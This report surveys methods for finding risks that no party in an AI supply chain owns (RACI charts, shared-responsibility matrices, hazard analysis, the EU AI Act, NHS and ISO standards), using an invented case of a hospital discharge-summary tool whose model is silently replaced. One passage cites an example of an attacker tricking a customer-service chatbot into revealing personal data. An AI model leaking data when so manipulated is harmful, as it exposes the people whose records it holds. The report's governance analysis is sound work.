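# Systematic methods for finding risks that no party in an AI deployment owns

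## What is an unowned risk, and why do AI deployments produce them?

An organisation that uses an AI system has seldom built all of it. One company trains the model, another builds a product around it, and the organisation that buys the product connects it to its own records and gives it to its staff. Each of them takes some precautions against harm. An unowned risk is a danger that calls for a precaution no party is both obliged and able to take. Engineers and managers have developed several methods for finding these risks on paper, before anyone is harmed. Some come from aviation and the chemical industry, others from project management, and most are older than the AI systems people now apply them to.

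Three parties appear in nearly every deployment. The developer trains the model, the integrator builds a product on it, and the deployer puts the product to use. These terms vary. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, call the middle party the "deployer" and the last one the "user". Real chains are also longer, and Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention*, add suppliers of data and computing power, and intermediaries who adapt or monitor models for others. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations in the AI industry and found about 9,700 organisations. Such a search does not capture private deals.

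### Losses, hazards and controls

A gas boiler in a rented flat illustrates the basic terms. A *loss* is an outcome that the people with a stake in a system find unacceptable, such as a tenant's death from carbon monoxide. A *hazard* is a state of the whole system that leads to a loss when outside conditions are bad enough. Here the hazard is carbon monoxide collecting in the flat, which harms nobody if the flat is empty but kills a tenant who is asleep on a cold night with the windows shut. A *control* is an action, rule or device that keeps the system out of the hazard or brings it back, such as a yearly boiler service. A *control gap* is a necessary control that is missing or ineffective, such as an alarm with a dead battery.

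The definitions of loss and hazard follow Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018), a manual for one of the hazard analysis methods. Leveson and Thomas distinguish the two because designers can control a hazard but often cannot control the other conditions that lead to a loss. The engineers of a nuclear plant cannot control the wind or the position of the nearest town, but they can prevent a release of radioactive material. Leveson and Thomas also warn against listing a broken part as a hazard. A cracked flue is one cause of fumes in the flat, and an analyst who starts from the flue may miss another cause, such as a blocked air vent.

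The handbook uses "control" very broadly, to include backup components, interlocks, maintenance procedures, insurance, the courts and even self-interest. AI deployments need a definition this broad because the missing control is often a test that someone should have repeated.

### What it takes to own a control

A party owns a control when it has accepted the duty to carry out the control and has the authority, information and means to do so. An *unowned control gap* is a control gap that exists because no party meets all four conditions. Many control gaps exist even though a party owns the control. If the landlord promised to change the alarm battery, had a key, knew the battery was flat and had a new one, but forgot to change it, the landlord still owned the control.

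Take the conditions away one at a time and the gap looks different each time.

- **Duty.** Landlord and tenant never settled who tests the alarm. Either could do it, and neither has agreed to.
- **Authority.** The tenant has taken on the job of keeping the boiler safe, but the lease forbids the tenant to let an engineer touch it.
- **Information.** The landlord has promised to repair any fault and may enter the flat. Nobody mentions that the alarm went off last week.
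- **Means.** The landlord has promised, may enter and knows about the fault, but cannot find or pay a qualified engineer.

The usual definition in risk management has fewer conditions. The IADC Lexicon, a glossary for the drilling industry, defines a *Risk Owner* as a person or entity "with the accountability and authority to manage a risk", wording it takes from an international standard, ISO Guide 73. This covers the duty and the authority, but not whether the owner hears of changes that call for action. An organisation can therefore name an owner for every risk in its register and still have a gap, because the person named may never hear of such a change.

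There is good support for adding information. The political theorist Dennis Thompson, looking back at large organisational failures, in *Designing Responsibility* (2017), observed that the people who knew of a defect may have lacked the power to mend it, while those with the power may not have known. Reed and colleagues take from the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor the view that a responsible party needs knowledge and control at the same time. Means could count as part of control, but it is worth listing separately, because a hospital may have every right to test an AI tool and no staff to do the testing. (The software engineer Ian Sommerville sorts weaknesses in responsibility more finely, into six kinds.)

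### Forgotten controls and controls left to someone else

Sometimes a risk goes unowned because every party has thought of the control for it but assumes another party is handling it. A tenant may assume that the landlord tests the alarm at the yearly service, while the landlord assumes that the tenant presses the test button now and then. If Hopkins and colleagues are right, similar misunderstandings are common in AI. They argue that nobody designed AI supply chains as wholes, and that this lack of planning has led to "assumptions of minimal responsibility".

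In other cases, nobody has thought of the control. A powerful new extractor fan in the kitchen can draw fumes from some boilers back into the room. If neither the landlord nor the tenant knows this, neither is relying on the other to check.

The difference affects which method to use. Asking the landlord and tenant separately who tests the alarm, then comparing their answers, may be enough to reveal that nobody does. The same exercise would miss the fan, because the two would agree on who does what and both leave the fan off the list. To find it, somebody has to start from the hazard, ask how fumes could collect in the flat, and work back to the fan.

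Real cases can be a mixture. For example, people may think to test a system when they buy it and do so properly, but never consider that they will need to repeat the test.

### Why AI supply chains produce these gaps

Part of the explanation is older than AI. *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (Thompson, 1980) describes "the problem of many hands": so many officials contribute to a government's decisions, in so many ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Helen Nissenbaum extended the point to computing in 1996, because teams write software and build other firms' components into it. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) describes how software supply has changed since then. Vendors used to assemble the parts into one finished product, but many parts now stay with their suppliers, who run them as online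 services and reserve the right to change or withdraw them.

Thompson's own remedy is to appoint named, independent and well-informed overseers who are accountable for monitoring an organisation's structure and proposing repairs. He admits that this creates more hands. Someone within a single organisation has the power to appoint an overseer, but a supply chain typically has no such person because, as Cobbe and colleagues point out, no single actor controls the whole chain.

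The same three authors introduced the term *accountability horizon* for the point beyond which a party cannot see. A firm generally knows its direct partners, and perhaps their partners, but little about data flows beyond them. The developer does not know what its customers' customers do with the model, and the deployer does not know how the developer trained or tested it. Suppliers update models regularly, and customers may lack the visibility or capacity to reassess them. No party both knows how the model is used and has the authority to change it.

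Cobbe and colleagues' argument supports the claim that an assessment one party carries out alone will miss things. They go further and conclude that approaches based on risk management are arguably not appropriate for these supply chains, which would leave little point in the methods for finding gaps. But their argument is conceptual, with no count of how often assessments fail, and they themselves suggest ways for parties to see further along the chain, such as tracking data as it passes between firms.

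Some risks arise only when components are combined, so even perfect knowledge of each component would miss them. Neumann and Singh (2026), in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*, give a hypothetical example. An employee writes to a company's mental-health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the combined text as a crisis, a language model writes a reply to match, and the passing remark ends up as a formal report to the employer. This can happen without any component failing. The classifier's supplier could test it thoroughly without ever seeing it combined with the database. Neumann and Singh criticize current audits for mostly examining the model alone or the finished application from outside, which misses what happens in between.

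Some of these combinations occur entirely among suppliers that a component's owner cannot see. *AI Supply Chains* (2025) uses the term "hidden interactions" for links among a component's more distant suppliers. For example, two upstream sources may contain the same data, and a model built on both may be overconfident about that data. A component owner who does not know about the link has no reason to monitor for the effect and may be unable to fix it.

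Secrecy is another cause. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses AI may be unaware of a risk that its suppliers built in. A supplier may know of the risk but not disclose it, most likely for commercial reasons. The supplier may not know of the risk either. Or the risk may come from the interaction of several suppliers' technologies and appear only in use. Asking the right supplier could close the gap only in the first case, because only then does someone in the chain already know of the risk. The other two cases require new analysis.

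### A different question from blame

Philosophers and lawyers also write about a "responsibility gap" or "accountability gap", usually meaning a problem about blame. An autonomous system does harm that nobody foresaw or could have prevented, and it seems unfair to hold any person responsible. An unowned control gap is a practical problem that exists before any harm. Either gap can occur without the other. A court may easily decide that a hospital must compensate a patient, although no party owned the check that would have prevented the injury. Even when every known control has a capable owner, an AI system may still do something so unexpected that nobody deserves blame. Thompson makes a similar distinction between looking back at an outcome and looking ahead at the design of an organisation, and the search for unowned gaps is part of looking ahead.

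### The example: a discharge summary

This report uses an invented case to compare the methods. A hospital uses an AI tool to draft discharge summaries, which family doctors read to learn what happened during a patient's stay and which medicines the patient should now take. Before launch, the integrator and the hospital checked a batch of drafts against the patients' charts and found that the drafts reliably recorded medication changes.

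Some months later the developer replaces the model but keeps the same address, model name and output format, so the integrator's software works as before. The new model does better on the developer's general tests, but it more often leaves out that the ward stopped a drug or changed a dose. Nobody repeats the comparison with the charts.

| Party | Its part | What it sees | Whom it expects to check for omissions |
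|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains and runs the model; decides when to replace it | Its own test results, no hospital charts | The integrator, who knows the use |
| Integrator | Builds and sells the drafting tool | Sample drafts and customers' complaints | The developer, who tests each new model |
| Records-system supplier | Passes notes and medication lists to the tool; stores the summaries | Whether data arrive in the right format | Anyone who deals with medical content |
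| Hospital | Buys the tool and sets the rules for its use | Charts and signed summaries, no notice of the new model | The integrator |
| Clinicians | Correct and sign each draft | One patient's chart and draft, with little time | The hospital, which approved the tool |

The loss is that a patient is injured by taking a drug or dose that the ward had changed. The hazard is that a patient goes home with a signed summary that omits the medication change. The bad outside conditions are that the family doctor prescribes from the summary and the patient does not notice the error. Defining the hazard as "the model omits the change" would be too narrow, because the records system could also fail to pass on the latest medication list. The control is a new check for omissions whenever the model changes.

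Clinicians also read every draft, but their review is a weak control against this kind of omission. Lin, Welch and colleagues (2026) explain in *OmitEHR* that a reader can check an invented statement against the chart, but can notice an omission only by going through the chart, deciding what matters and looking for it in the summary. They cite a review of 147 AI-written chart summaries in which clinicians flagged 46 omissions and 5 inventions. Omissions and inventions were much closer in frequency in an evaluation of emergency-department summaries written by GPT-4, an older model, with omissions in 47% of summaries and inventions in 42%. None of these figures is specific to medication. Lin and colleagues also built a tool that searches for omissions at a cost of 3 to 13 cents a summary, so a repeat check need not be expensive, but somebody has to know when to run it.

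The silent replacement is also realistic. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, found that the model name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. Of the nine providers they examined, two published a central list of the dated version each general name currently refers to, and none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model in service is the one that underwent the safety evaluation.

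The hospital cannot rely on the developer's tests either. Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) argue in *Test Before You Deploy* that a provider cannot anticipate the requirements of each application. They propose that the deploying organisation write down its own requirements, test against them, and hold back any update that fails. In a small trial with 25 programming prompts and several versions of Anthropic's Claude, database and login code stayed stable across versions, while results changed for tasks with strict output formats. They also report a database function that passed every test one day and failed one test the next, and suspect an unannounced change. A single case is weak evidence of that, because the same model often gave different answers to the same prompt.

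A customer can hold back an update only if it has the authority to refuse it. All nine providers in Abraham and Bucknall's paper offer dated or numbered versions, so in many cases the integrator could have asked for a fixed one. But providers retire old versions. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, while Amazon's cloud platform listed it until September. A fixed version's retirement date would give the integrator and the hospital a deadline for repeating the check, but they would still have to agree which of them does it.

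## What does a RACI chart show when several organisations share an AI system?

The hospital and the integrator in the discharge-summary example still have to agree which of them repeats the check for omissions. A common way to record such an agreement is a RACI chart, a table with activities down the side, parties along the top, and a letter in each cell showing that party's role in the activity. Managers mostly draw these charts for people inside one organisation. When the columns are separate companies, a chart can still reveal disagreements about who does a listed activity. But it won't reveal activities that nobody listed, and the letters don't give one company any power over another.

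### The four letters

RACI stands for responsible, accountable, consulted and informed. *Role & Responsibility Charting (RACI)*, a guide for managers by Smith and Erwin, defines the responsible party as the one who does the work. Several parties can share this role. The accountable party answers for the result and has the final say, including a veto. Consulted parties give advice before a decision, and informed parties hear about it afterwards.

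The first rule of RACI charting is that every activity has exactly one A, the accountable party. If there is none, nobody faces any consequence when the job doesn't get done. If there are several, each may feel entitled to the final say, according to the University of Connecticut's article *The Benefits of RACI Charting* (2017). New Mexico State University's *RACI Matrix Quick Guide* (2026) is slightly looser, saying that a task should "usually" have one accountable role.

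"Responsible" and "accountable" mean nearly the same thing in ordinary English, and NMSU lists confusing them as a common mistake. In the hospital example, the integrator's engineers might compare the drafts with the charts (R), while the hospital decides whether the result is good enough (A).

### Filling in the chart and checking it

Smith and Erwin recommend that a group of four to ten people make the chart in five steps. The group picks a work process, starting with those that have a high impact. It uses interviews or a brainstorm to list 10 to 25 activities, each beginning with a verb such as "approve" or "inspect", and leaves out generic ones such as attending meetings. It lists the roles, which can include customers and suppliers, by job rather than by name, so that the chart stays valid when staff change. It fills in the Rs, then the As, then the Cs and Is. Finally, it sends the draft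 to everyone on the chart who missed the meeting, and corrects it.

The group then reads along each row. If a row has no A, nobody is accountable for that task, and if it has several, it is unclear who decides. If it has an A but no R, nobody is doing the work that someone is accountable for. A row with no C or I may mean that the departments involved don't talk to each other.

Reading down the columns turns up other problems. A party with many Rs may not be able to keep up with them all. A party with too many As may be a bottleneck or, as UConn points out, may be checking its own work. When the columns are companies, one that never has a C or an I may also be a problem, because a supplier three contracts away can't pick up news informally the way someone inside a single organisation can.

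Much of the benefit of a RACI chart comes from the disagreements that arise while people fill it in. Smith and Erwin distinguish what people think their job is, what others expect of them, and what they actually do. Filling in the chart reveals the first two, but it captures the third only if somebody checks how the work is done.

### The discharge summary on a chart

Before launch, the five parties in the hospital example might have agreed on this chart. A real one would be longer.

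| Activity | Developer | Integrator | Records-system supplier | Hospital | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test and release each new model | A, R | | | | |
| Build and maintain the drafting tool | | A, R | C | C | |
| Pass notes and medication lists to the tool | | C | A, R | I | |
| Compare sample drafts with charts before launch | | R | | A, R | C |
| Correct and sign each draft | | | | I | A, R |
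| Investigate errors that clinicians report | | A, R | C | I | C |

Every row has one accountable party (A) and at least one responsible party (R), and no party looks overloaded. The chart satisfies the main RACI rule, but the patient is still in danger.

The first row has no C or I, so nobody outside the developer hears about a new model. The developer's column has none either, so the developer never hears about errors on the wards. Suppose the parties fill both gaps by adding an I for the integrator and the hospital in the first row and an I for the developer in the last. The hospital now receives a notice when the model changes. Smith and Erwin mention that an informed party may have to act on what it hears, but an I doesn't record what it must do, and nobody has yet been assigned to compare the new drafts with the patients' charts.

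That gap appears only when somebody adds a seventh row, "Repeat the comparison with charts after a model change", and asks each party to fill it in. No party assigns the A to itself. The developer assigns it to the integrator, the integrator to the developer, the hospital to the integrator, and the clinicians to the hospital.

It matters that the organisations answer separately. If the hospital's project manager had filled in the chart alone, the seventh row would have had a single A, under the integrator, and passed every check. Circulating the draft for comments should catch this if the integrator reads it.

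*Governing Mental-State Inference* (2026), a proposal for regulating AI that infers people's states of mind, gives the model provider the task of recording a model's conditions and limits, and the deploying institution the task of validating it for the particular use. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other. By the same principle, the hospital should hold the A, perhaps with the integrator doing the work. The hospital also needs to know when to start, so the chart needs an eighth row, "Give notice of a model change", with the A under the developer.

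### Charts for AI governance

Engel and Duske (2025), in *AI Governance in Large-Scale Organizations*, built a RACI chart that assigns the core activities of AI governance to roles, both for the organisation as a whole and for individual AI systems. They used design science, a method in which researchers build something for practical use and study it, and drew on published literature and interviews with nine AI governance leaders from multinational organisations. They concluded that top executives should hold accountability centrally, while responsibility should be spread among specialised AI roles.

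This is useful to a large company organising itself, but less so to the hospital and its suppliers. Nine interviewees is a small group, and multinationals can afford specialised roles that a hospital may lack. The accountable executives also have authority over the people who do the work, so they can settle a dispute about who does what, but no one can do that for four separate organisations. The interviews also could not reveal an activity that all nine leaders and the literature had overlooked.

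Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, used a responsibility matrix differently, as a guide for outside assessors. Its columns are six groups of people, from leaders to affected communities, and its rows are the stages of an AI system's life, from deciding its purpose to monitoring it in use. Assessors use the matrix to see which stages to ask each group about. They then interview these people and collect data, code and documents, which gives them some chance of learning what people actually do.

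Kim and colleagues tried the process on a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing-assistance tool at a public agency, interviewing 11 people, and also asked six experts for their opinion. The first trial showed that interview questions were missing for some roles and stages, so the team added them before the second. They call their evidence exploratory and say that properly testing effectiveness would need a long randomised study. Still, the missing questions are a small demonstration that even specialists' lists have gaps, and that trying a list on a real system can reveal them.

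### Ready-made charts from cloud computing

Parties that don't want to start from scratch can use a shared-responsibility matrix, which divides tasks between a supplier and its customer in advance. These matrices began in cloud computing. A firm with its own datacentre is responsible for everything in it, but when the firm moves to the cloud, some of that work passes to the provider. Microsoft's *Shared responsibility in the cloud* divides security tasks according to whether the customer rents bare computing power (infrastructure as a service), a managed platform to build on (platform as a service) or a finished application (software as a service).

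Microsoft's shared responsibility model for AI has three layers. The platform layer runs the AI model, the application layer is the software that calls it, and the usage layer covers what people do with it. Usage-layer tasks include user training, identity and access, and data security, while plugins belong to the application layer. The customer has the most to do when it brings its own model and the least when it buys a finished product such as Copilot, so Microsoft recommends starting with finished products.

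The *AI Controls Matrix* (2025), from an industry body called the Cloud Security Alliance, is a spreadsheet of security controls with a column for who owns each one. It covers more parties, five in all, and most of them have a counterpart in the hospital example.

| Party in the matrix | Its part | In the hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Develops, trains and distributes models | Developer |
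| Orchestrated service provider | Runs platforms that connect and govern models | Integrator, if it runs such a platform |
| Application provider | Builds the application and secures its own product | Integrator |
| AI customer | Uses the service and applies controls inside its own organisation | Hospital |
| Cloud service provider | Supplies and secures the underlying infrastructure | Whoever hosts the model |

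The records-system supplier has no obvious place in this list. According to *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (Bregkou, 2026), the current version has 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with separate guidance for each of the five parties. That is far more than a brainstorm would produce, but the domains concern security, so the hospital would probably still have to add its own rows for clinical content. Resilient Cyber's *Entering the AI Controls Matrix* notes that some controls have a single owner while others are shared. Marking a control as shared doesn't show which of the parties sharing it is accountable.

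The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), another industry group, tries to keep to the one-A rule. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) divides an AI system into five layers (business and usage, information, application, platform, and model provider) and names eight kinds of party, including data suppliers. The framework's detailed tables mark each party as accountable, responsible, supporting or not involved. For example, the application developer is accountable for an application's safety systems, the organisation using the application is responsible, and the other parties have supporting roles.

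The rule is hard to follow. CoSAI's summary table of layers and service types would fail Smith and Erwin's row check, since 11 of the customer's 20 cells read "Shared". For rented infrastructure, all five layers are "customer-owned" in the customer's row and "provider-managed" in the provider's row, although the legend defines both terms as ownership.

CoSAI also describes a problem very close to the hospital's, warning that without clear assignments, healthcare organisations cannot determine "who validates model changes". Yet none of its tables has a row for repeating a test after a model change. The nearest entries require the model provider to document its changes and customers on a managed platform to evaluate models. A customer that buys a finished application, as the hospital did, is marked "N/A" at the model layer, where the change happens. The hospital could argue that the integrator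 should repeat the check, because the application developer is accountable for the application's safety systems. The integrator could reply that the same table makes the hospital responsible for them.

### An A without authority

Smith and Erwin insist that authority must accompany accountability, which is achievable inside one organisation. UConn lists the complaint "I have the responsibility, but not the authority to get the job done" as a sign that a team needs a RACI exercise, and a manager who hears it can usually grant the authority.

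If the hospital is accountable (A) for the repeat check, it has a veto by definition, but it cannot stop the developer from replacing the model or make the integrator stay on the old version. It can stop using the tool, and anything more depends on its contracts. CoSAI sets no consequences in its framework for a party that fails in its duty, and tells organisations to deal with such failures in their contracts.

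A chart that looks correct is therefore weak evidence that a control has an owner with the duty, authority, information and means to run it. An A (accountable) records a duty only if the party has agreed to it, and it assigns authority without showing that the party has it. A C (consulted) or an I (informed) shows only that information is supposed to be shared. No letter shows whether a party has the means to do its part, although checking each column for overload partly covers this.

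Assigning accountability by component can also miss harms that come from a combination of components, each working as intended. CoSAI gives the example of an attacker who tricks a customer-service chatbot into revealing personal data. The model provider is accountable for the model's weakness to such tricks, the platform provider for isolating one customer from another, the application developer for the guardrails, and the deploying organisation for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. This division is sensible and would help after an incident, but it doesn't make anyone accountable for how the components behave together, as in Neumann and Singh's example of a chatbot that reported an employee to the employer. CoSAI does expect the deploying organisation to oversee all the layers, but that organisation has the least power over the upper end of the chain.

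### Duties that change hands

Many charts divide work by stage, with one party accountable for building a system and another for running it. *AI Lifecycle Transfer of Governance & Risk Control from Seller to Buyer*, a comment on a draft of the US government's AI risk framework, covers 13 stages and topics. The seller has full control of testing and validation. At deployment, control passes to the buyer, who takes on monitoring, input data and usage. The seller again controls system updates, and the buyer has little or no say over them beyond what it can get into the contract.

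Each entry is reasonable, but a check repeated after an update falls under more than one of them. The seller controls testing and updates, while the buyer monitors how well the system works in the buyer's own setting. Each side can therefore point to an entry that gives the job to the other. A duty that continues for the whole life of a system needs its own row, with a party that remains accountable (the A in RACI) after the handover.

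### Where the rows come from

Smith and Erwin list "an action not included on the chart (that should be)" among the common faults in a chart, but none of their checks would find a missing action, because the checks apply only to rows and columns that already exist. Their own sample chart divides the care of a family dog between a mother, a father and the children. It covers feeding, playing, the vet, two daily walks, washing and cleaning up, but not who looks after the dog when the family goes on holiday.

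The advice to keep charts short makes this worse. NMSU counts too much detail as a mistake, and UConn advises against charting who makes the coffee. That is good advice for a project team, but in the hospital it might produce a single row, "Test the tool", with an A under the hospital. Everyone would agree to that row without noticing that they had different ideas about how often to test.

Published lists have similar omissions. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (2025), a survey of AI governance, recommends agreeing on a responsibility matrix before deployment. It lists nine things that need an owner, including validation, deployment approval and incident response, but it omits repeating the validation. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) would be a better guide on this point, because it calls on institutions to specify which changes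 require a new validation and gives a new model as an example.

Redrawing a chart with different rows and columns can also reveal gaps. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) replaces a chart of twelve activities and seven roles with one of seven governance functions and four institutional layers. Unlike the first chart, the second shows that the external layer is neither accountable for nor consulted on anything, although every record is ultimately meant for it.

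Language models can now draft RACI charts in seconds, and CoSAI supplies instructions for this. The instructions require the model to assign exactly one accountable party per component and to "Never leave accountability ambiguous". They also ask for a list of gaps as a safeguard, but a model that follows the first instruction could still mark a company as accountable for a duty it has never agreed to, which would hide the fact that no one owns that duty.

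RACI charts also go out of date. Smith and Erwin warn of "drift" in how people see their roles, and advise against charting a process that will soon change. That advice is hard to apply to an AI service whose supplier regularly replaces the model, because another change is always coming.

There is little direct evidence on how much these charts help in AI deployments. *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance* (2025) recommends a matrix of stakeholders and stages as a blueprint for organisations, and in the same passage calls for research into how useful it is. The main reason to use a chart anyway is that it takes little effort. CoSAI's full programme takes 30 days of planning, 90 days of implementation and a further year to mature, but a basic chart needs only a spreadsheet and a meeting. In the hospital example, the people at that meeting would have discovered that the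 developer and the integrator were each relying on the other, but only if somebody had asked about model changes.

The parties can derive the rows from a hazard instead of brainstorming them. If the hazard is a patient going home with a summary that omits a medication change, they list every control that has to work to prevent it. Hazard analyses such as STPA identify these controls systematically, and each control can become a row. The parties then fill in the cells separately and compare their answers.

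## Do laws, standards and contracts assign every control?

Laws, technical standards and contracts also assign duties, so some cells of the hospital's chart may already have an answer that the parties didn't choose. For each control, an analyst can check which law, standard or contract assigns it, to which party, and whether that party has the authority, information and means to carry it out.

Two controls in the discharge-summary example still have no owner: giving notice of a model change and repeating the comparison with the patients' charts. European and English rules, where they apply, mostly make the integrator, the hospital or both responsible for the comparison. They do much less to make the developer tell the integrator or the hospital about the new model.

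### Providers and deployers in the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act reserves most of its safety duties for "high-risk" systems. A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or access to essential services. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that needs an outside body's approval under the laws listed in Annex I, such as those on medical devices.

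Under the Act, the *provider* is the party that puts a system on the market under its own name. In the hospital example, the integrator is the provider and the hospital is the *deployer*. The developer counts as the provider of a general-purpose model, a role with separate, lighter duties.

*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (Schnurr, 2026) explains that the provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks over its whole life, keep its accuracy consistent and collect data on how it performs in use. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, deployers must follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, keep its logs and appoint competent people with the authority to oversee it. If deployers have reason to think that the system presents a risk even when they use it as instructed, they must suspend it and inform the provider and the authorities.

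This would give the repeat comparison to the integrator, while the hospital monitors the tool and stops using it if problems appear. The division is sensible, but deployers may not recognise their share. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, written by an adviser who helps deployers prepare for the Act, lists "That is the vendor's job" as a common misconception. One adviser's impression is weak evidence, but it matches what the hospital in the example believes.

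In December 2026 none of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to apply in August 2026, but in July the EU adopted an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, that delayed them. The law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* that the delay covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III, which include Articles 25 and 26. The duties will now apply from 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 for systems in Annex I products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas. According to the preamble to the amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* in the Official Journal of the European Union, late technical standards and late national arrangements for checking compliance placed an extra burden on companies.

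The duties may not apply to the drafting tool at all. Annex III doesn't list clinical paperwork, so the tool would probably be high-risk only if it counted as a medical device that needs outside approval, and a tool that drafts text for a doctor to sign might not count as one.

### When a buyer takes over the provider's duties

A deployer can become a provider without meaning to. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, anyone in the supply chain becomes the provider of a high-risk system if they put their own name on one, make a "substantial modification" to one, or use an ordinary system for a high-risk purpose. Annex III lists the triage of emergency patients as high-risk, so a hospital that used a general chatbot for this would become a provider, with all of a provider's duties.

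The chatbot's original provider would then have to help. Since the July amendments, this help expressly includes technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But the original provider does not have to provide any of this if it has clearly specified that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. One sentence in the terms of use could therefore leave the hospital with every duty of a provider and no right to the information it needs. That sentence also serves as a warning to the hospital, but it protects patients only if somebody there reads it.

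Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system and each outside supplier of a model, tool or service used in it to agree in writing what information, technical access and other help the provider will get. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

Such an agreement could naturally include a promise to give notice of model changes, but the Act doesn't specifically require one. Schnurr distinguishes "push" arrangements, where the supplier volunteers information, from "pull" arrangements, where the customer requests it, and recommends combining them. A push arrangement suits model updates because the customer may not know there is anything to ask about.

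Developers of general-purpose models have already had a duty since August 2025 to keep documentation up to date and available to firms that build on the model. Reed and colleagues describe these obligations as generic, so the documentation won't address the risks of a particular customer's use. Firms also mostly have to seek out the documentation themselves. The developer in the example could update its documentation on the day it replaces the model, and the integrator's software would keep running without anyone having read the update.

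### Roles in the NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001

The AI Risk Management Framework (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) are both voluntary and apply whatever a system's legal category. ISO/IEC 42001 is an international standard for managing AI inside an organisation, and auditors can certify a company against it.

The NIST framework recommends that an organisation document its roles and lines of communication, adopt policies for risks from third-party software and data, and plan for failures in high-risk third-party systems. It also recommends monitoring pre-trained models as part of routine maintenance. The accompanying playbook, which NIST will revise after updating the framework, adds an inventory of AI systems that could be used to answer questions such as "when was this model last refreshed?" Trying to answer that question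 would show the hospital that it doesn't know when its drafting tool was last refreshed.

ISO/IEC 42001 requires top management to assign responsibilities and authority. Its annex of controls includes one for allocating responsibilities between the organisation, its partners, suppliers, customers and other third parties. An organisation can leave out an annex control if it justifies the omission.

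Both texts address one organisation at a time. The developer, the integrator and the hospital could each hold a certificate and a clear record of who does what, even if their records contradict one another. An auditor who visits only one of them may not see the contradiction.

### Paired safety files in English healthcare

In England, two standards cover the handover of a health IT product. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 applies to the hospital or other care organisation that uses the product. Under these standards, each party appoints a clinical safety officer and writes a risk management plan, a hazard log and a safety case report, which argues that the system is acceptably safe.

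The manufacturer first analyses the risks of its product and documents its findings. According to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?*, any health organisation considering the product can ask for these documents and should receive them. The hospital then analyses the risks of using the product on its own wards.

This handover can reveal duties that a manufacturer cannot perform. The *Clinical Referral clinical safety case report*, for example, lists 34 potential hazards, classes nine of them as implementation issues, and has a section for hazards "transferred to implementation". A transferred hazard shows the hospital the danger that makes a task necessary, while a letter on a RACI chart would show only that the hospital has the task. The hospital still has to accept the transfer and find the staff to act on it.

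The current versions of both standards date from 2018. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* explains that health and care bodies still only have to "have regard to" them. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow for standards that these bodies must comply with and that can also bind IT suppliers. NHS England expects to use these powers in future revisions. Its public consultation on the revision closed in September 2026.

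NHS England also held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in 2025. All of them identified important gaps in the standards, including in how they cover AI governance, complex interactions between systems and collaboration across organisations. They also wanted better monitoring after a system goes live.

Both standards require an organisation to reassess risk when a system is modified. If the hospital is in England, the integrator should therefore reassess its tool after the model change, and the hospital should reassess how its wards use the tool. But a company that sells a general-purpose model isn't ordinarily a health IT manufacturer, so the standards cover the handover from integrator to hospital but ordinarily not the earlier one from developer to integrator, where the unannounced model change occurs.

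### The car industry's interface agreement

Car makers face a similar problem, because suppliers develop much of the electronics in a car. ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, requires a *development interface agreement* when a customer and a supplier share safety-related development. The agreement lists each company's safety manager, the safety activities each will carry out, and the information and documents they will exchange. The customer must also assess whether the supplier can do the work, and the supplier must report safety problems during development.

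These requirements nearly meet the four conditions for owning a control. Both companies accept their duties in advance and arrange the flow of information, and someone assesses the supplier's means. The fourth condition, authority, depends on what the contract lets each side do. The agreement covers only the activities that one of the two companies thought to list.

It doesn't extend to standard parts that a car maker buys off the shelf, and a language model sold on identical terms to thousands of customers resembles such a part. ISO 26262 has another mechanism, the *safety element out of context*, for components developed without a particular vehicle in mind. The supplier writes down its assumptions about how customers will use the component, and the car maker checks that they hold in the vehicle. In the hospital example, the developer assumes that the integrator will test each new model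 for omissions. If the developer had to send the integrator that assumption in writing, they could discover the misunderstanding before any patient went home with a faulty summary.

### The model change, text by text

The table applies the check to the two missing controls.

| Text | Who gives notice of the new model | Who repeats the comparison with charts | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
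| EU AI Act, if the tool is high-risk | The developer, if its agreement with the integrator includes this | The integrator | The duties start in 2027 or 2028, and the integrator has no charts |
| NIST framework and ISO/IEC 42001 | Whoever each organisation's own policy names | Whoever each organisation's own policy names | Nothing makes the separate policies agree |
| DCB0129 and DCB0160 | The integrator, in a revised safety case | The integrator for the product, the hospital for its use | The developer is outside both standards |
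| An agreement modelled on ISO 26262 | Whoever the agreement names | Whoever the agreement names | The developer must be willing to sign |

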